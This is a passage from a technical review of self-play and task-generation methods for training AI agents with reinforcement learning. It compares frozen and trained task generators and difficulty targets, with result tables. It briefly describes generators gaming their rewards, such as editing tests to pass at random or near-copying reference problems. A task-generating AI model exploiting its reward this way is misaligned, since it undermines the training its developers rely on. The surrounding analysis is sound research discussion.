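In one banking task, a customer with three accounts asked the agent to check their cash-machine fees. The agent succeeded in only one of eight attempts, usually failing because it missed one of the errors. Kimi-K3 wrote a similar task in which the customer points out an obvious error, which can lead the agent to stop checking. The agent passed five to seven of eight attempts at the new task and later mastered it. Its successes on the original task rose to five, then fell to four. By step 42 they were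 down to two, partly because the agent had started to make a different mistake.

The table shows success rates on test tasks. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned agents.

| Domain and agent size | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO on fixed tasks | *SENTINEL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 27 billion | 48.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Banking, 9 billion | 39.2 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Retail, 4 billion | 75.8 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
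| Airline, 4 billion | 68.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

*SENTINEL* leads in every row, but the test sets are small. Five points equal two of the 40 banking tasks or one of the 20 airline tasks, averaged over a few runs of each test. Wang and colleagues also report the checkpoint that did best on those same tasks. The share of mixed groups in training is more direct evidence that the new tasks suited the agent. It rose from 57.7% to 61.2% in banking with the larger agent, from 56.6% to 64.1% in retail and from 43.0% to 56.7% in airline.

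Further banking experiments suggest that the tasks need to be adapted to the current agent. When Kimi-K3 wrote new tasks without seeing how the agent had failed, the success rate was 55.8%, no better than with fixed tasks. It was 56.7% when Kimi-K3 wrote all the tasks before training, based on the starting agent's failures. Reusing the tasks from an earlier *SENTINEL* run also gave 56.7%, because many no longer matched what the agent could do. Training only on tasks built from partly solved ones gave 60.0%, so the harder and easier variants added little.

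Wang and colleagues note that Kimi-K3's ability limits which tasks the system can create. Even so, the larger agent it helped to train did better on the banking tests than Kimi-K3 itself, which succeeded on 53.3% of them. Writing a task is easier than solving it in one respect, because Kimi-K3 starts with the deciding rules, while the agent has to find them during a conversation.

### Feedback signals and a stronger writer

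Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, describe their method as mutual evolution of the agent and its data. They too update only the agent. Qwen3-Max, a large fixed model, writes the tasks after looking at rollouts that show one of three signals:

- **Forgetting:** the agent fails a task that it recently solved.
- **Boundary:** some attempts at a task succeed and others fail.
- **Rarity:** a rollout contains a pattern of actions that makes up less than about 5% of those seen so far.

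Qwen3-Max summarizes what went wrong, then explores the environment again, starting from that summary. It turns what it finds into a new task with a proposed solution, and a model tries the solution in the real environment. The task enters training if the attempt succeeds or at least earns a positive reward. Training starts with 100 tasks written without feedback, and Qwen3-Max adds more every ten steps.

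Yang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and on BFCL. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored 35.7 on AppWorld and 63.0 on BFCL, compared with 28.6 and 58.0 using GRPO on fixed synthetic tasks. Over the same baseline, a 30-billion-parameter agent gained 6.0 points on AppWorld and 3.0 on BFCL, while a 7-billion-parameter agent gained only 1.2 on AppWorld and 5.5 on BFCL.

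They then removed parts of the method for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Version | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed synthetic tasks | 28.6 | 58.0 |
| New tasks from random exploration | 30.4 | 60.5 |
| Full method | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| No forgetting signal | 30.4 | 60.0 |
| No boundary signal | 33.3 | 61.0 |
| No rarity signal | 33.9 | 60.5 |
| No check of new tasks | 27.4 | 58.5 |

Without the check, the new tasks barely helped on BFCL and left the agent slightly worse on AppWorld than it would have been without them. A frozen generator therefore needs a check too. Forgetting was the most useful signal, perhaps because a task the agent has solved before is almost certainly solvable.

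Yang and colleagues also varied the model that writes the tasks. The next table gives BFCL scores for the same 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Task writer | Initial tasks only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 58.0 | 63.0 |

Feedback helped with every generator, including one the same size as the agent. But the strongest generator without feedback did better than the weakest one with it, so much of the appeal of a frozen generator may come from using a larger model that somebody else has already trained. The feedback steps took about 10% of the training time on AppWorld and 13% on BFCL. These figures don't include the price of calls to a commercial model.

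### A fixed 8B model as the whole environment

A frozen generator can be small. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B to write the tasks, play the user, generate responses from tools that exist only as descriptions, and judge the result. GRPO updates only the agent, even when the agent and the simulator start as the same model.

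A single difficulty level, on a scale of about 1 to 100, adjusts the tasks to the agent's progress. The judge gives each rollout a reward of −1, 0 or 1. If the average over a batch is above 0.5, the level rises by 3, and if it is below 0, the level falls by 3. A higher level means more tools, longer conversations, vaguer requests, less expert users, less detailed instructions for the agent and stricter grading. To keep the tasks varied, the program often picks some of these settings at random within the current level.

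Like the batch-wide success rate in *GenEnv*, this average can hide a mix of trivial and impossible tasks. The level also reached its maximum about halfway through training, so the schedule could not make tasks any harder after that.

Tang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9 to 46.4. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the choice of test tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The agent also gained about 2 or 3 points on each of three customer-service tests, where the intervals overlap almost completely. Training took 30 hours on eight GPUs.

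With the difficulty fixed at its highest level throughout, the multi-turn score was 41.5, which suggests that the schedule helped. But when Tang and colleagues fixed only the number of tools at its highest level and let everything else follow the schedule, the score fell to 27.4, far below the untrained agent's. It is hard to see why fixing one setting should do more harm than fixing all of them, so results may vary a lot between runs, which makes the schedule's benefit less certain.

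The judge matched a rule-based scorer on 87% of 410 test rollouts. It tended to err by being too lenient, and the scorer marked as wrong 28% of the rollouts the judge approved. However, in a manual check of 20 disputed or failed cases, the scorer was too strict in about half. A stronger simulator did not reliably help. Replacing Qwen3-8B as the simulator with a compressed version of a 397-billion-parameter model raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's multi-turn score from 35.6 to 37.9, but lowered the 8-billion-parameter agent's from 46.4 to 41.3.

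## Is a 50% success rate the right target?

A developer has to decide which tasks to train the agent on, whether or not the generator is also trained. Many of the methods described so far favour tasks with a success rate near 50%. The usual argument is that these tasks produce the largest updates, but the size of an update is only loosely related to how much the agent learns from it.

### Where the one-half rule comes from

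Guo and colleagues derive the rule for REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the reward r is 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline equal to p. The gradient from one rollout, which sets the direction and size of the update, is

```
g = (r − p) × s
```

where s, the score function, is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that rollout. A success has probability p and gives r − p = 1 − p. A failure has probability 1 − p and gives r − p = −p. If s has the same average squared length, c, after successes and failures, the expected squared length of g is

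```
c × [p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p²] = c × p(1 − p)
```

This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and largest at p = 0.5.

Guo and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the average squared length of s stays between two fixed limits after both successes and failures. The expected squared gradient then lies between two curves that both peak at a 50% success rate, but it can peak elsewhere. If the average squared length of s is three times as large after a success as after a failure, the peak moves to 39%.

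The squared gradient also includes noise. Suppose an agent chooses between a right and a wrong tool, and a logistic function turns its one adjustable weight into the probability of choosing the right one. Its expected squared gradient peaks at success rates of 21% and 79% and dips at 50%, because surprising outcomes produce large gradients. This agent breaks the assumption, since the length of s depends on p. But its average gradient, which determines the overall effect of many updates, is exactly p(1 − p). This is largest at 50%, so 50% is still the right target for this agent.

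### What changes under GRPO

Guo and colleagues train their agent with GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Repeating the calculation with that division gives a flatter curve. In a group of eight rollouts with k successes, the squared advantages add up to

```
k × (8 − k)/k + (8 − k) × k/(8 − k) = 8
```

for every k from 1 to 7. If the score functions of different rollouts point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths, a group with one success therefore produces as large an update as a group with four. The success rate then matters only through the chance of a mixed group, which is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

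| Success rate | p(1 − p), relative to its peak | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

On this measure, with eight rollouts, a task the agent solves 25% of the time is nearly as good as one it solves 50% of the time. With 32 rollouts, so is a task it solves 10% of the time.

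The successes may instead all push the weights one way and the failures another. The size of the update then depends on the sum of the absolute advantages, which is largest at four successes out of eight, and the expected squared update is again proportional to p(1 − p). Real rollouts probably fall between these two cases. The expected squared update peaks at a 50% success rate in both, but missing that rate could reduce it a lot or very little.

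Neither calculation distinguishes a helpful update from a harmful one, such as an update towards a wrong reference answer.

### Finding the target with few rollouts

Even if 50% is the best target, eight rollouts per task give only a rough idea of which tasks are near it. If the agent's true success rate is 50% on one task and 30% on another, the 30% task will get the higher reward 21% of the time, and the two will tie another 25% of the time. About 50 rollouts of each task are enough to bring the ranking error below 5%, but the bound that Guo and colleagues prove guarantees this only with 493.

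Noise also shifts the target of a reward that favours harder tasks. *Absolute Zero* rewards its generator with 1 − p-hat, or nothing if every attempt fails, so with eight attempts the generator earns most when exactly one succeeds. But on a task with a true success rate of 12.5%, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time. If p is the true success rate, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at p = 26%. With 32 attempts, the peak moves to 11%.

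In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a rescaled version of this reward when training one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. They put the best success rate at around 20%, which is the rate that earns the bug writer the most reward. The model may learn more about repairing bugs at a different rate.

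In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite this work as their reason for targeting tasks that the agent solves one to three times out of eight. They count four successes as too easy. They don't compare this range with others or train an agent on the tasks, so their experiments can't show whether it is a good target.

They do show a more efficient way to reach a chosen band of success rates. They run the agent on one large pool of tasks, then train a small classifier to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a new task falls in the band. On Python puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter agent, the share of generated tasks in the band rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training the generator on live rollouts took more than twice as many attempts by the agent, and the share reached only 14.0%.

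### Experiments that moved the target

Three experiments that varied the target reached different conclusions. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) selects problems from an existing pool by predicting their success rates. Targets of 30% and 70% both did worse than 50% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a total. The 30% target selected too many problems that the model never solved, and the 70% target selected too many that it always solved.

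Some of this damage probably came from bad predictions. If a problem's true success rate is 30%, all eight attempts at it will fail only 6% of the time. Many of the problems selected at the 30% target must therefore have been harder than predicted. The predictions were less accurate at both alternative targets.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, changed the generator's reward in *Absolute Zero* to one that peaks at a 50% success rate. Final validation accuracy fell by 2% in their experiments, which used coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. But in *SPICE*, which writes questions from documents, a reward that peaks at 50% did about 4 points better than the *Absolute Zero* reward.

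The source of the reference answers may explain the disagreement. In *Absolute Zero*, a Python interpreter computes the answers, so a low success rate usually means the task is hard. *SPICE* doesn't check its generator's answers, so a low success rate is more likely to mean the reference answer is wrong. Rewarding harder questions would then select more of these mistakes. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and differences of a few points between single runs may be noise.

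The best target may also differ from task to task. *VICO* (2026), which rewrites visual tasks to suit the model in training, assumes that the benefit of a task is proportional to p(1 − p) and subtracts a cost for moving its success rate away from that of the original. The best target is then

```
0.5 + ρ × (original success rate − 0.5)
```

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when edits are costly or the model has little room to improve. If the model solves the original 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the target is 65%. This result follows from the assumptions and isn't a measurement, but it gives a good reason to settle for an easier task when making it harder would spoil it.

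### Equal success rates, unequal value

A task can have the target success rate and still teach the agent nothing. Wei and colleagues give the example of a bug writer that can edit the tests. It could write a test that passes at random half the time, whatever repair the agent makes. They also describe a generator that sets only long multiplication problems and adds digits as the agent improves. The success rate stays on target, but the agent practises only one skill.

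Two older ideas from curriculum design, regret and learning progress, avoid some of these problems. Regret is the best possible agent's score minus the current agent's score. PAIRED, the method that rewards an environment builder for the gap between two agents' scores, uses the second agent's score as an estimate of the best possible score. Learning progress is how much practice raises the agent's success rate. The next table applies four rewards to five travel tasks, using invented success rates.

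| Task | Agent now | Second agent | Agent after practice | Half-success reward | 1 − p reward | Regret | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tool that fails at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheapest flight within a week | 50% | 90% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refund under an unusual rule | 25% | 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Trip with twenty bookings | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
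| Flight that doesn't exist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two tasks earn the same reward under any rule based only on the agent's success rate. Regret differs between them and is zero for the impossible task. But it is highest for the trip with twenty bookings, which the agent never completes and so can't learn from under GRPO. Learning progress avoids this mistake too, but measuring it requires training the agent on each candidate task or group of tasks.

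*CompassPlay* (2026) reimplements SOAR, a method that trains a copy of the agent on a group of generated problems and rewards the generator for the copy's improvement on reference problems. Each step needed 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. The agent finished with lower scores than it started with, but this was a single run that departed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

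### Rewarding a question for its influence

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, estimate learning progress without the extra training runs. They use a small development set, a collection of questions with known answers that represent what the agent should learn. For a small update to the weights,

```
new score ≈ old score + (gradient of the score) · (update)
```

so an update helps if it points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the development score. Suppose a model has two weights and its development score rises when the first one increases, which is the direction (1, 0). One question would move the weights by (3, 4) and another by (−3, 4). The agent could have a 50% success rate on both, and the updates are equally large, but the cosine of the angle with the helpful direction is +0.6 for the first and −0.6 for the second. The first question helps and the second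 does harm.

The generator and the agent start from the same model but have separate weights. Neither uses tools. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent answers every development question eight times, and the program computes the direction that would raise its score.
2. The generator reads 128 textbook passages and writes eight questions with answers from each.
3. The agent answers each generated question eight times, and the program estimates the update that the question would cause. This estimate allows for the way the optimizer, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight.
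4. The generator's reward for each question is the cosine between that update and the direction from step 1.
5. The program updates the generator, then trains the agent on the generated questions, using the generator's answers as reference answers.

These rewards are noisy and often close together, so dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would inflate meaningless differences between questions from the same passage. Chen and colleagues add the batch's average standard deviation to the denominator to prevent this. Performance on mathematics and general reasoning fell to about the level reached with a frozen generator when they used standard GRPO for the generator instead, or when they ignored the optimizer in step 3.

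The main experiments used 12,260 textbook passages and 800 development questions from the science part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The table gives average scores for an agent with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | General reasoning | Mathematics and physics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
| *R-Zero* | 37.1 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 37.6 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
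| *INFUSER*, average of three runs | 40.6 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 53.3 |

*INFUSER*'s lead is clearly larger than the variation between its runs only in general reasoning, a category of four tests that includes SuperGPQA. In mathematics and physics, the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 points, more than twice the lead over *Absolute Zero*, and at 4 billion parameters *Absolute Zero* did slightly better.

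Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the trained generator with either a frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model or a frozen 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In another test, they removed the generator and trained the agent directly on the 800 development questions. The next table shows gains over the untrained agent and the spread of *INFUSER*'s three main runs.

| Source of training questions | General reasoning | Mathematics and physics |
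|---|---|---|
| Frozen 8B generator | +6.0 | +2.6 |
| Frozen 32B generator | +7.5 | +3.3 |
| Development questions only | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| *INFUSER*, run used for this comparison | +7.2 | +7.2 |
| *INFUSER*, average of three runs | +6.2 | +5.4 |
| *INFUSER*, weakest run in mathematics | +6.0 | +2.2 |

The trained 8B generator also beat the frozen 32B one on coding but did worse on medicine. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the generator matters more than its size for reasoning but less for knowledge. But the *INFUSER* scores in this comparison match those of the best of the three main runs, and the weakest run gained less in mathematics than either frozen generator did. Each frozen generator had only one run. The comparison therefore shows that a small trained generator can beat a much larger frozen one, but not that it usually will.

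The development questions account for much of the benefit. An agent trained directly on them largely memorized them, scoring 86.5%, but it also scored 38.4% on the other 9,038 science questions in SuperGPQA, compared with 39.2% for *INFUSER*. The size of the development set also matters. A 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.1 with 100 questions and 32.4 with 200, both below the 33.2 it reached with a frozen generator. It averaged 33.5 with 800.

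A comparison of two models gives better evidence that the generated questions improved. Chen and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The gap in accuracy, which is close to regret, grew from 5.0 to 13.6 points over 90 rounds. Both models would tend to get broken questions wrong, so the growing gap suggests that the questions became harder without becoming unsolvable.

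These experiments don't isolate the effect of replacing a difficulty reward with an influence reward, because *R-Zero* and *Absolute Zero* differ from *INFUSER* in many other ways. *CompassPlay* comes closer by changing only the generator's reward in the *Absolute Zero* system, from 1 − p-hat to the cosine similarity between a task's gradient and the gradient on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Over three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average coding score rose from 56.9 to 58.4 and the mathematics score from 47.7 to 50.4. The mathematics gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between *CompassPlay*'s runs.

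Computing the gradients also makes each step take about a third longer. After 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the lead over a reward for hard tasks was a modest 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The experiment didn't include a reward that peaks at 50%.

A generator that can see the reference problems can earn a high influence reward by copying them. In a second *CompassPlay* experiment, the generator wrote new theorems based on one that the agent had already proved, and the proof of that theorem supplied the reference gradient. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the original. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced that share to below 0.5%. *INFUSER* avoids the problem by keeping the development questions out of the generator's prompt.

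## Does a trained generator beat a frozen one?

A better reward for the generator is useful only if training the generator is worthwhile. Several teams have tested this with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method and measure how much worse the agent performs. In the relevant ablations, they stop updating the generator's weights but keep prompting it for tasks.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

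A fair test would train the same agent twice, starting from the same generator. Both runs would use the same filter, number of training tasks and total computing time, but only one would update the generator. Computing time is the hardest of these to match, because the run with the frozen generator skips the updates. The time saved should go back into that run, most obviously to write and filter more candidate tasks.

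Suppose each run can afford 100,000 attempts by the agent for judging tasks, at eight attempts per task. The trained run spends 20,000 of them on working out the generator's rewards, which leaves enough to score 10,000 candidates. The frozen run can score 12,500. If 40% of the trained generator's candidates pass the filter, it supplies 4,000 tasks, and the frozen generator can match that with a pass rate of 32%. In general, if the generator's training takes up a share s of the scoring budget, it supplies more usable tasks only if it multiplies the pass rate by more than

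```
1 / (1 − s)
```

which is 1.25 when s is 20%. This rule only counts tasks. Training could still win at a lower pass rate if it led the generator to useful kinds of task that the frozen one would almost never write.

### The published comparisons

Guo and colleagues compared *GenEnv* with three alternatives. In the first, called random, the same 7-billion-parameter generator writes four new variations of each training task every epoch but never learns. In the second, called static, it writes five variations of each of the 544 original tasks before training starts. The third uses variations that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, wrote in advance. Acikgoz and colleagues and Xia and colleagues each ran one version in which the starting model, with no further training, wrote all the tasks.

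*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) guides its generator with a library of "skills", which are written recipes for types of task. One recipe, for booking a table at a restaurant found in an earlier search, includes rules, an example and a check that the booking uses the restaurant's identifier from that search. The library starts with 15 recipes for tool-calling tasks and gains about 20 each round, while the program retires those that have become too easy. The generator uses recipes for half of the agent's training tasks and invents the rest without them.

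Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, train an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their generator first proposes an answer, such as the film *Cinderella*. A program then finds a chain of Wikipedia sentences that leads to it, such as from Northern Ireland to Belfast to the director Kenneth Branagh to the film. The generator turns this chain into a question, and its reward is highest when the agent answers correctly half of the time.

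The table gives *GenEnv*'s scores out of 1 and the others out of 100.

| Study and replacement for the trained generator | Agent and test | Trained | Replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, frozen ("random") | 7B, BFCL | 0.458 | about 0.41 or 0.34 | "12.3%" |
| Guo and colleagues, tasks written once ("static") | 7B, BFCL | 0.458 | lower | – |
| Guo and colleagues, tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7B, BFCL | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.020 |
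| Acikgoz and colleagues, frozen | 1.5B, five tool-calling tests | 47.84 | 41.65 | 6.19 |
| Xia and colleagues, frozen | 8B, mathematics | 58.2 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
| Xia and colleagues, frozen | 8B, general reasoning | 36.7 | 29.5 | 7.2 |
| *Skill Self-Play*, frozen | 4B, seven tool-calling tests | 66.7 | 64.1 | 2.5 |
| *Skill Self-Play*, frozen, with outdated difficulty scores | 4B, seven tool-calling tests | 66.7 | 63.5 | 3.2 |
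| Luo and colleagues, frozen | 7B, seven question-answering tests | 38.2 | 33.7 | 4.5 |

Guo and colleagues don't make clear whether their 12.3% difference is relative or in points, so the table gives both possible scores. *Skill Self-Play* reports an average of 64.6 for the frozen generator, a loss of 2.1 points, but the seven test scores it lists for that generator average 64.1.

The trained generator does better than the frozen one in every comparison. However, none of the scores is reported with the number of seeds (independent training runs) or the spread between runs. The comparisons also don't match computing time, because the frozen generators skipped the updates and got no extra computation to make up for it.

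Two of the gaps each depend heavily on a single test. More than half of the loss in *Skill Self-Play* comes from a set of JavaScript problems, on which the agent fell 10.0 points, to below its score before training. On the other six tests, it lost an average of 1.3 points. Nearly half of the loss that Luo and colleagues report comes from Bamboogle, a test whose questions require combining facts. Without it, the gap shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.7. By comparison, the standard deviation across *INFUSER*'s three runs was 2.8 points in mathematics and physics. The other two papers' tests may be more or less noisy, but a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence.

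### How far a frozen generator gets

A frozen generator can provide most of the gain. In the experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues, the agent started at 24.85, so the frozen generator accounted for 73% of the full gain. The share was also 73% in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, and it was 61% in *Skill Self-Play*.

*Agent0* is the exception, because the agent trained with a frozen generator did worse than the untrained model. The untrained model scored 49.2 in mathematics even without a Python interpreter, compared with 46.8 after training on the frozen generator's problems. The 11.4-point gap between using a trained generator and a frozen one therefore reflects the harm from those problems as well as the benefit of training the generator. Majority-vote labels may have contributed to the harm, but they can't fully explain it, because *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* improved its agents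 using such labels and a frozen generator.

Another possible cause is the starting model. Xia and colleagues use a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues found that a frozen 3-billion-parameter base model also made its agent worse, and they suggest that low-quality tasks accumulated because their rule-based filter couldn't catch them. A frozen 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model worked much better. Training the generator more than compensated for the weaker starting model, as the 7-billion-parameter agent reached 35.4 with a trained 3-billion-parameter base model and 33.7 with the larger frozen one.

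### What training teaches the generator

Some of the benefit of training the generator comes from learning to write valid tasks, and a filter might provide that part without training. When Acikgoz and colleagues trained the generator without its difficulty reward, the agent scored 43.54, which is 1.9 points more than with a frozen generator. This gain presumably comes from better-formed, more coherent tasks. The difficulty reward accounts for the rest of the trained generator's advantage.

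In *Agent0*, most of the trained generator's lead over the frozen one depends on the bonus for tool use. Without the bonus, the lead in mathematics was only 1.9 points. A developer could also encourage tool use with a frozen generator by having it generate many problems and keeping those on which the agent runs code most often. Xia and colleagues didn't test this.

Luo and colleagues measured how the questions themselves changed.

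| | Before generator training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 27.6% | 42.4% |
| Questions that give away the answer | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Valid questions that need two or more steps | 28.3% | 45.3% |

A simple program can detect questions that contain their own answers, so the generator doesn't need to be trained to avoid them. The change in the last row is harder to reproduce with a filter. The share of all questions that are both valid and need several steps (the first row multiplied by the last) rose from 7.8% to 19.2%. A frozen generator would have to write about two and a half times as many questions to supply the same number, and the filter would have to identify the valid, multi-step ones.

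This fits the pattern in the agent's scores. The trained generator's advantage averaged 1.3 points on the three tests of general questions and 6.9 points on the four tests that require combining facts. The frozen generator was slightly ahead on one of the general tests.

### Keeping up with the agent

*Skill Self-Play* most directly tests whether the generator needs to keep up with the agent. Before each round, the current agent answers every candidate task ten times. Its success rate on each task determines both the generator's reward and whether the task enters training. Two of the ablations kept training the agent but used its starting version to measure the difficulty of new tasks.

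| Agent that judges difficulty | Frozen generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| Current agent | 64.1 | 66.7 |

The agent scored 60.2 before training and gained 3.3 points even with a frozen generator and outdated difficulty scores. Training the generator to suit the outdated agent added almost nothing, while training it to suit the current agent added 2.5 points. If these differences are real, the benefit comes from following the agent's progress, and training the generator on old results isn't worthwhile.

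Although the generator's weights were frozen in this experiment, the library of recipes and the generator's prompts kept changing. Freezing the library while training the weights lowered the average to 64.4. Removing the library lowered it to 64.1, the same as freezing only the weights. Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *R-Zero*, conclude that both the weights and the library need to change. But the scores suggest that a developer who can't train the generator could get a similar benefit from updating its prompts, as *CoEvolve* does with the agent's recent failures.

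In *STRETCH the Boundaries*, Yu, Lee and Feng (2026) train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to negotiate prices and to write code for planning problems with limited resources. They compare different generator set-ups and conclude that continually matching task difficulty to the agent is critical for sustained improvement.

Yu and colleagues use one network as both generator and agent, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training the generator. Even without a reward for writing tasks, the generator changes whenever the agent learns. Using an old copy of the network to write tasks prevents this, but that copy lacks any task-writing ability the network would have gained from solving problems. They also fine-tune the network after each epoch on its own successful tasks and solutions, which trains both roles at once.

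A frozen generator may not be the reason an agent stops improving. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended their training to five rounds with a generator that kept learning, their smaller agents still peaked around the third round, and only the 3-billion-parameter agent kept improving. To show that freezing causes a plateau, an experiment would need to train agents with both frozen and trained generators for long enough to see whether those with the trained generator avoid it.

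### Less data, or more?

Guo and colleagues argue that their trained generator is more efficient than Gemini, a stronger fixed model, because *GenEnv* scored 0.458, while 3.3 times as much Gemini data gave a score of only 0.438. This ratio compares the 1,777 samples in the Gemini dataset with the 544 original tasks, and leaves out the tasks that *GenEnv* generates during training. If the trained generator writes four variations of each task per epoch, as the random version does, it produces 21,760 variations over ten epochs, about 12 times as many samples as the Gemini dataset contains.

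*GenEnv* may still be cheaper, since a 7-billion-parameter model costs less to run than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the result doesn't show that its agent learned from fewer tasks. It also doesn't separate the effect of training the generator from the effect of writing fresh tasks, because Gemini wrote all its tasks in advance, without any information about the agent's performance. A better test would have Gemini write new tasks in every epoch, with the agent's latest results in its prompt.

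The static version has a similar problem. Its agent trained on a fixed set of 3,264 samples, including the originals, and used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of GRPO. Any of these differences could explain why it did worse.

The comparison with the random version is the cleanest of the three, because that version also writes fresh tasks throughout and differs only in the generator's updates. Guo and colleagues also report that with the trained generator, the share of tasks the agent always solved rose higher and the share it never solved fell faster, which they take as a sign of faster learning. But each agent was attempting its own generator's tasks, so the trained generator may have written easier ones. It is also odd to count a growing share of always-solved tasks as a benefit when the generator is trained to write tasks that the agent solves half the time.

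### Equal filtering and extra sampling

Defenders of frozen generators would want a test in which the frozen generator has the same filter as the trained one and uses the time saved by not training to generate more candidates. None of these six studies reports such a test.

In *GenEnv* and the search-agent study, neither the trained nor the frozen version filters the agent's tasks by difficulty. Luo and colleagues screen questions with fixed rules, so the agent trains on many that are far too easy or too hard. Even with the trained generator, the agent failed all five attempts on 43.8% of valid questions and succeeded every time on another 34.6%, leaving only 21.6% with mixed results. A difficulty filter would probably help both versions, but might help the frozen one more, since nothing else adjusts its tasks to the agent.

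Those figures also show that a generator can be useful even when most of its questions miss the target. When Luo and colleagues rewarded their generator for low success rates instead, the share of questions with mixed results fell to 12.8%, but the agent's average score fell by only 1.6 points.

Acikgoz and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and *Skill Self-Play* filter tasks by difficulty. They describe their frozen versions as changing only the generator, so the filter was presumably the same. In *Skill Self-Play*, the agent trains on 8,000 accepted tasks per round. If the frozen generator had to fill the same quota, it got extra attempts to replace rejected tasks, which would make this the fairest of the comparisons. It also has the smallest gap between the trained and frozen versions. But Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates each version needed or how long each took.

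The results consistently favour training, but they are less convincing than they look because all these teams were proposing a method with a trained generator. If training made no difference, five independent comparisons would all favour it only 3% of the time. But a team whose frozen generator did just as well would have had less reason to publish its method. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, which favours a frozen generator, reports the opposite result, a small lead over *R-Zero*. It comes closest to the test that defenders of frozen generators want, since it scores and rewrites the generator's tasks, but it covers only mathematics.

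### The price of scoring a task

Estimating a task's difficulty can take far more work than training the agent on that task. In *Skill Self-Play*, each round needs at least 80,000 answers to score the 8,000 tasks it keeps, and more for those it rejects. The table breaks down the method's running time.

| Stage | Share of running time |
|---|---|
| Writing, scoring and filtering the agent's tasks | 57.0% |
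| Training the generator, including scoring its tasks | 24.3% |
| Training the agent | 10.2% |
| Updating the library of recipes | 6.5% |
| Testing and other work | 2.0% |

The work in the first row takes more than five times as long as training the agent, and a frozen generator would still require it. Freezing the generator would save only the time spent training it, which is 24.3% of the total. Spending that time on the first row instead would allow about 43% more candidates, so by the rule given earlier, training the generator supplies more usable tasks only if it raises the pass rate by more than 43%.

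The threshold is probably lower for Acikgoz and colleagues. Their generator trains on 2,000 tasks per round with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts. If the filter also uses eight attempts for each of its 10,000 candidates, that adds 80,000, or 40 for every task it keeps. Training would then account for about 17% of all attempts and would have to raise the pass rate by 20% to break even.

Luo and colleagues saw the share of valid questions rise by 54%, which would clear both thresholds. The other systems may not improve as much, and they filter for more than validity. But the result suggests extra sampling alone may not be enough for a frozen generator to catch up. It would also need better instructions or a filter that picks out better tasks.

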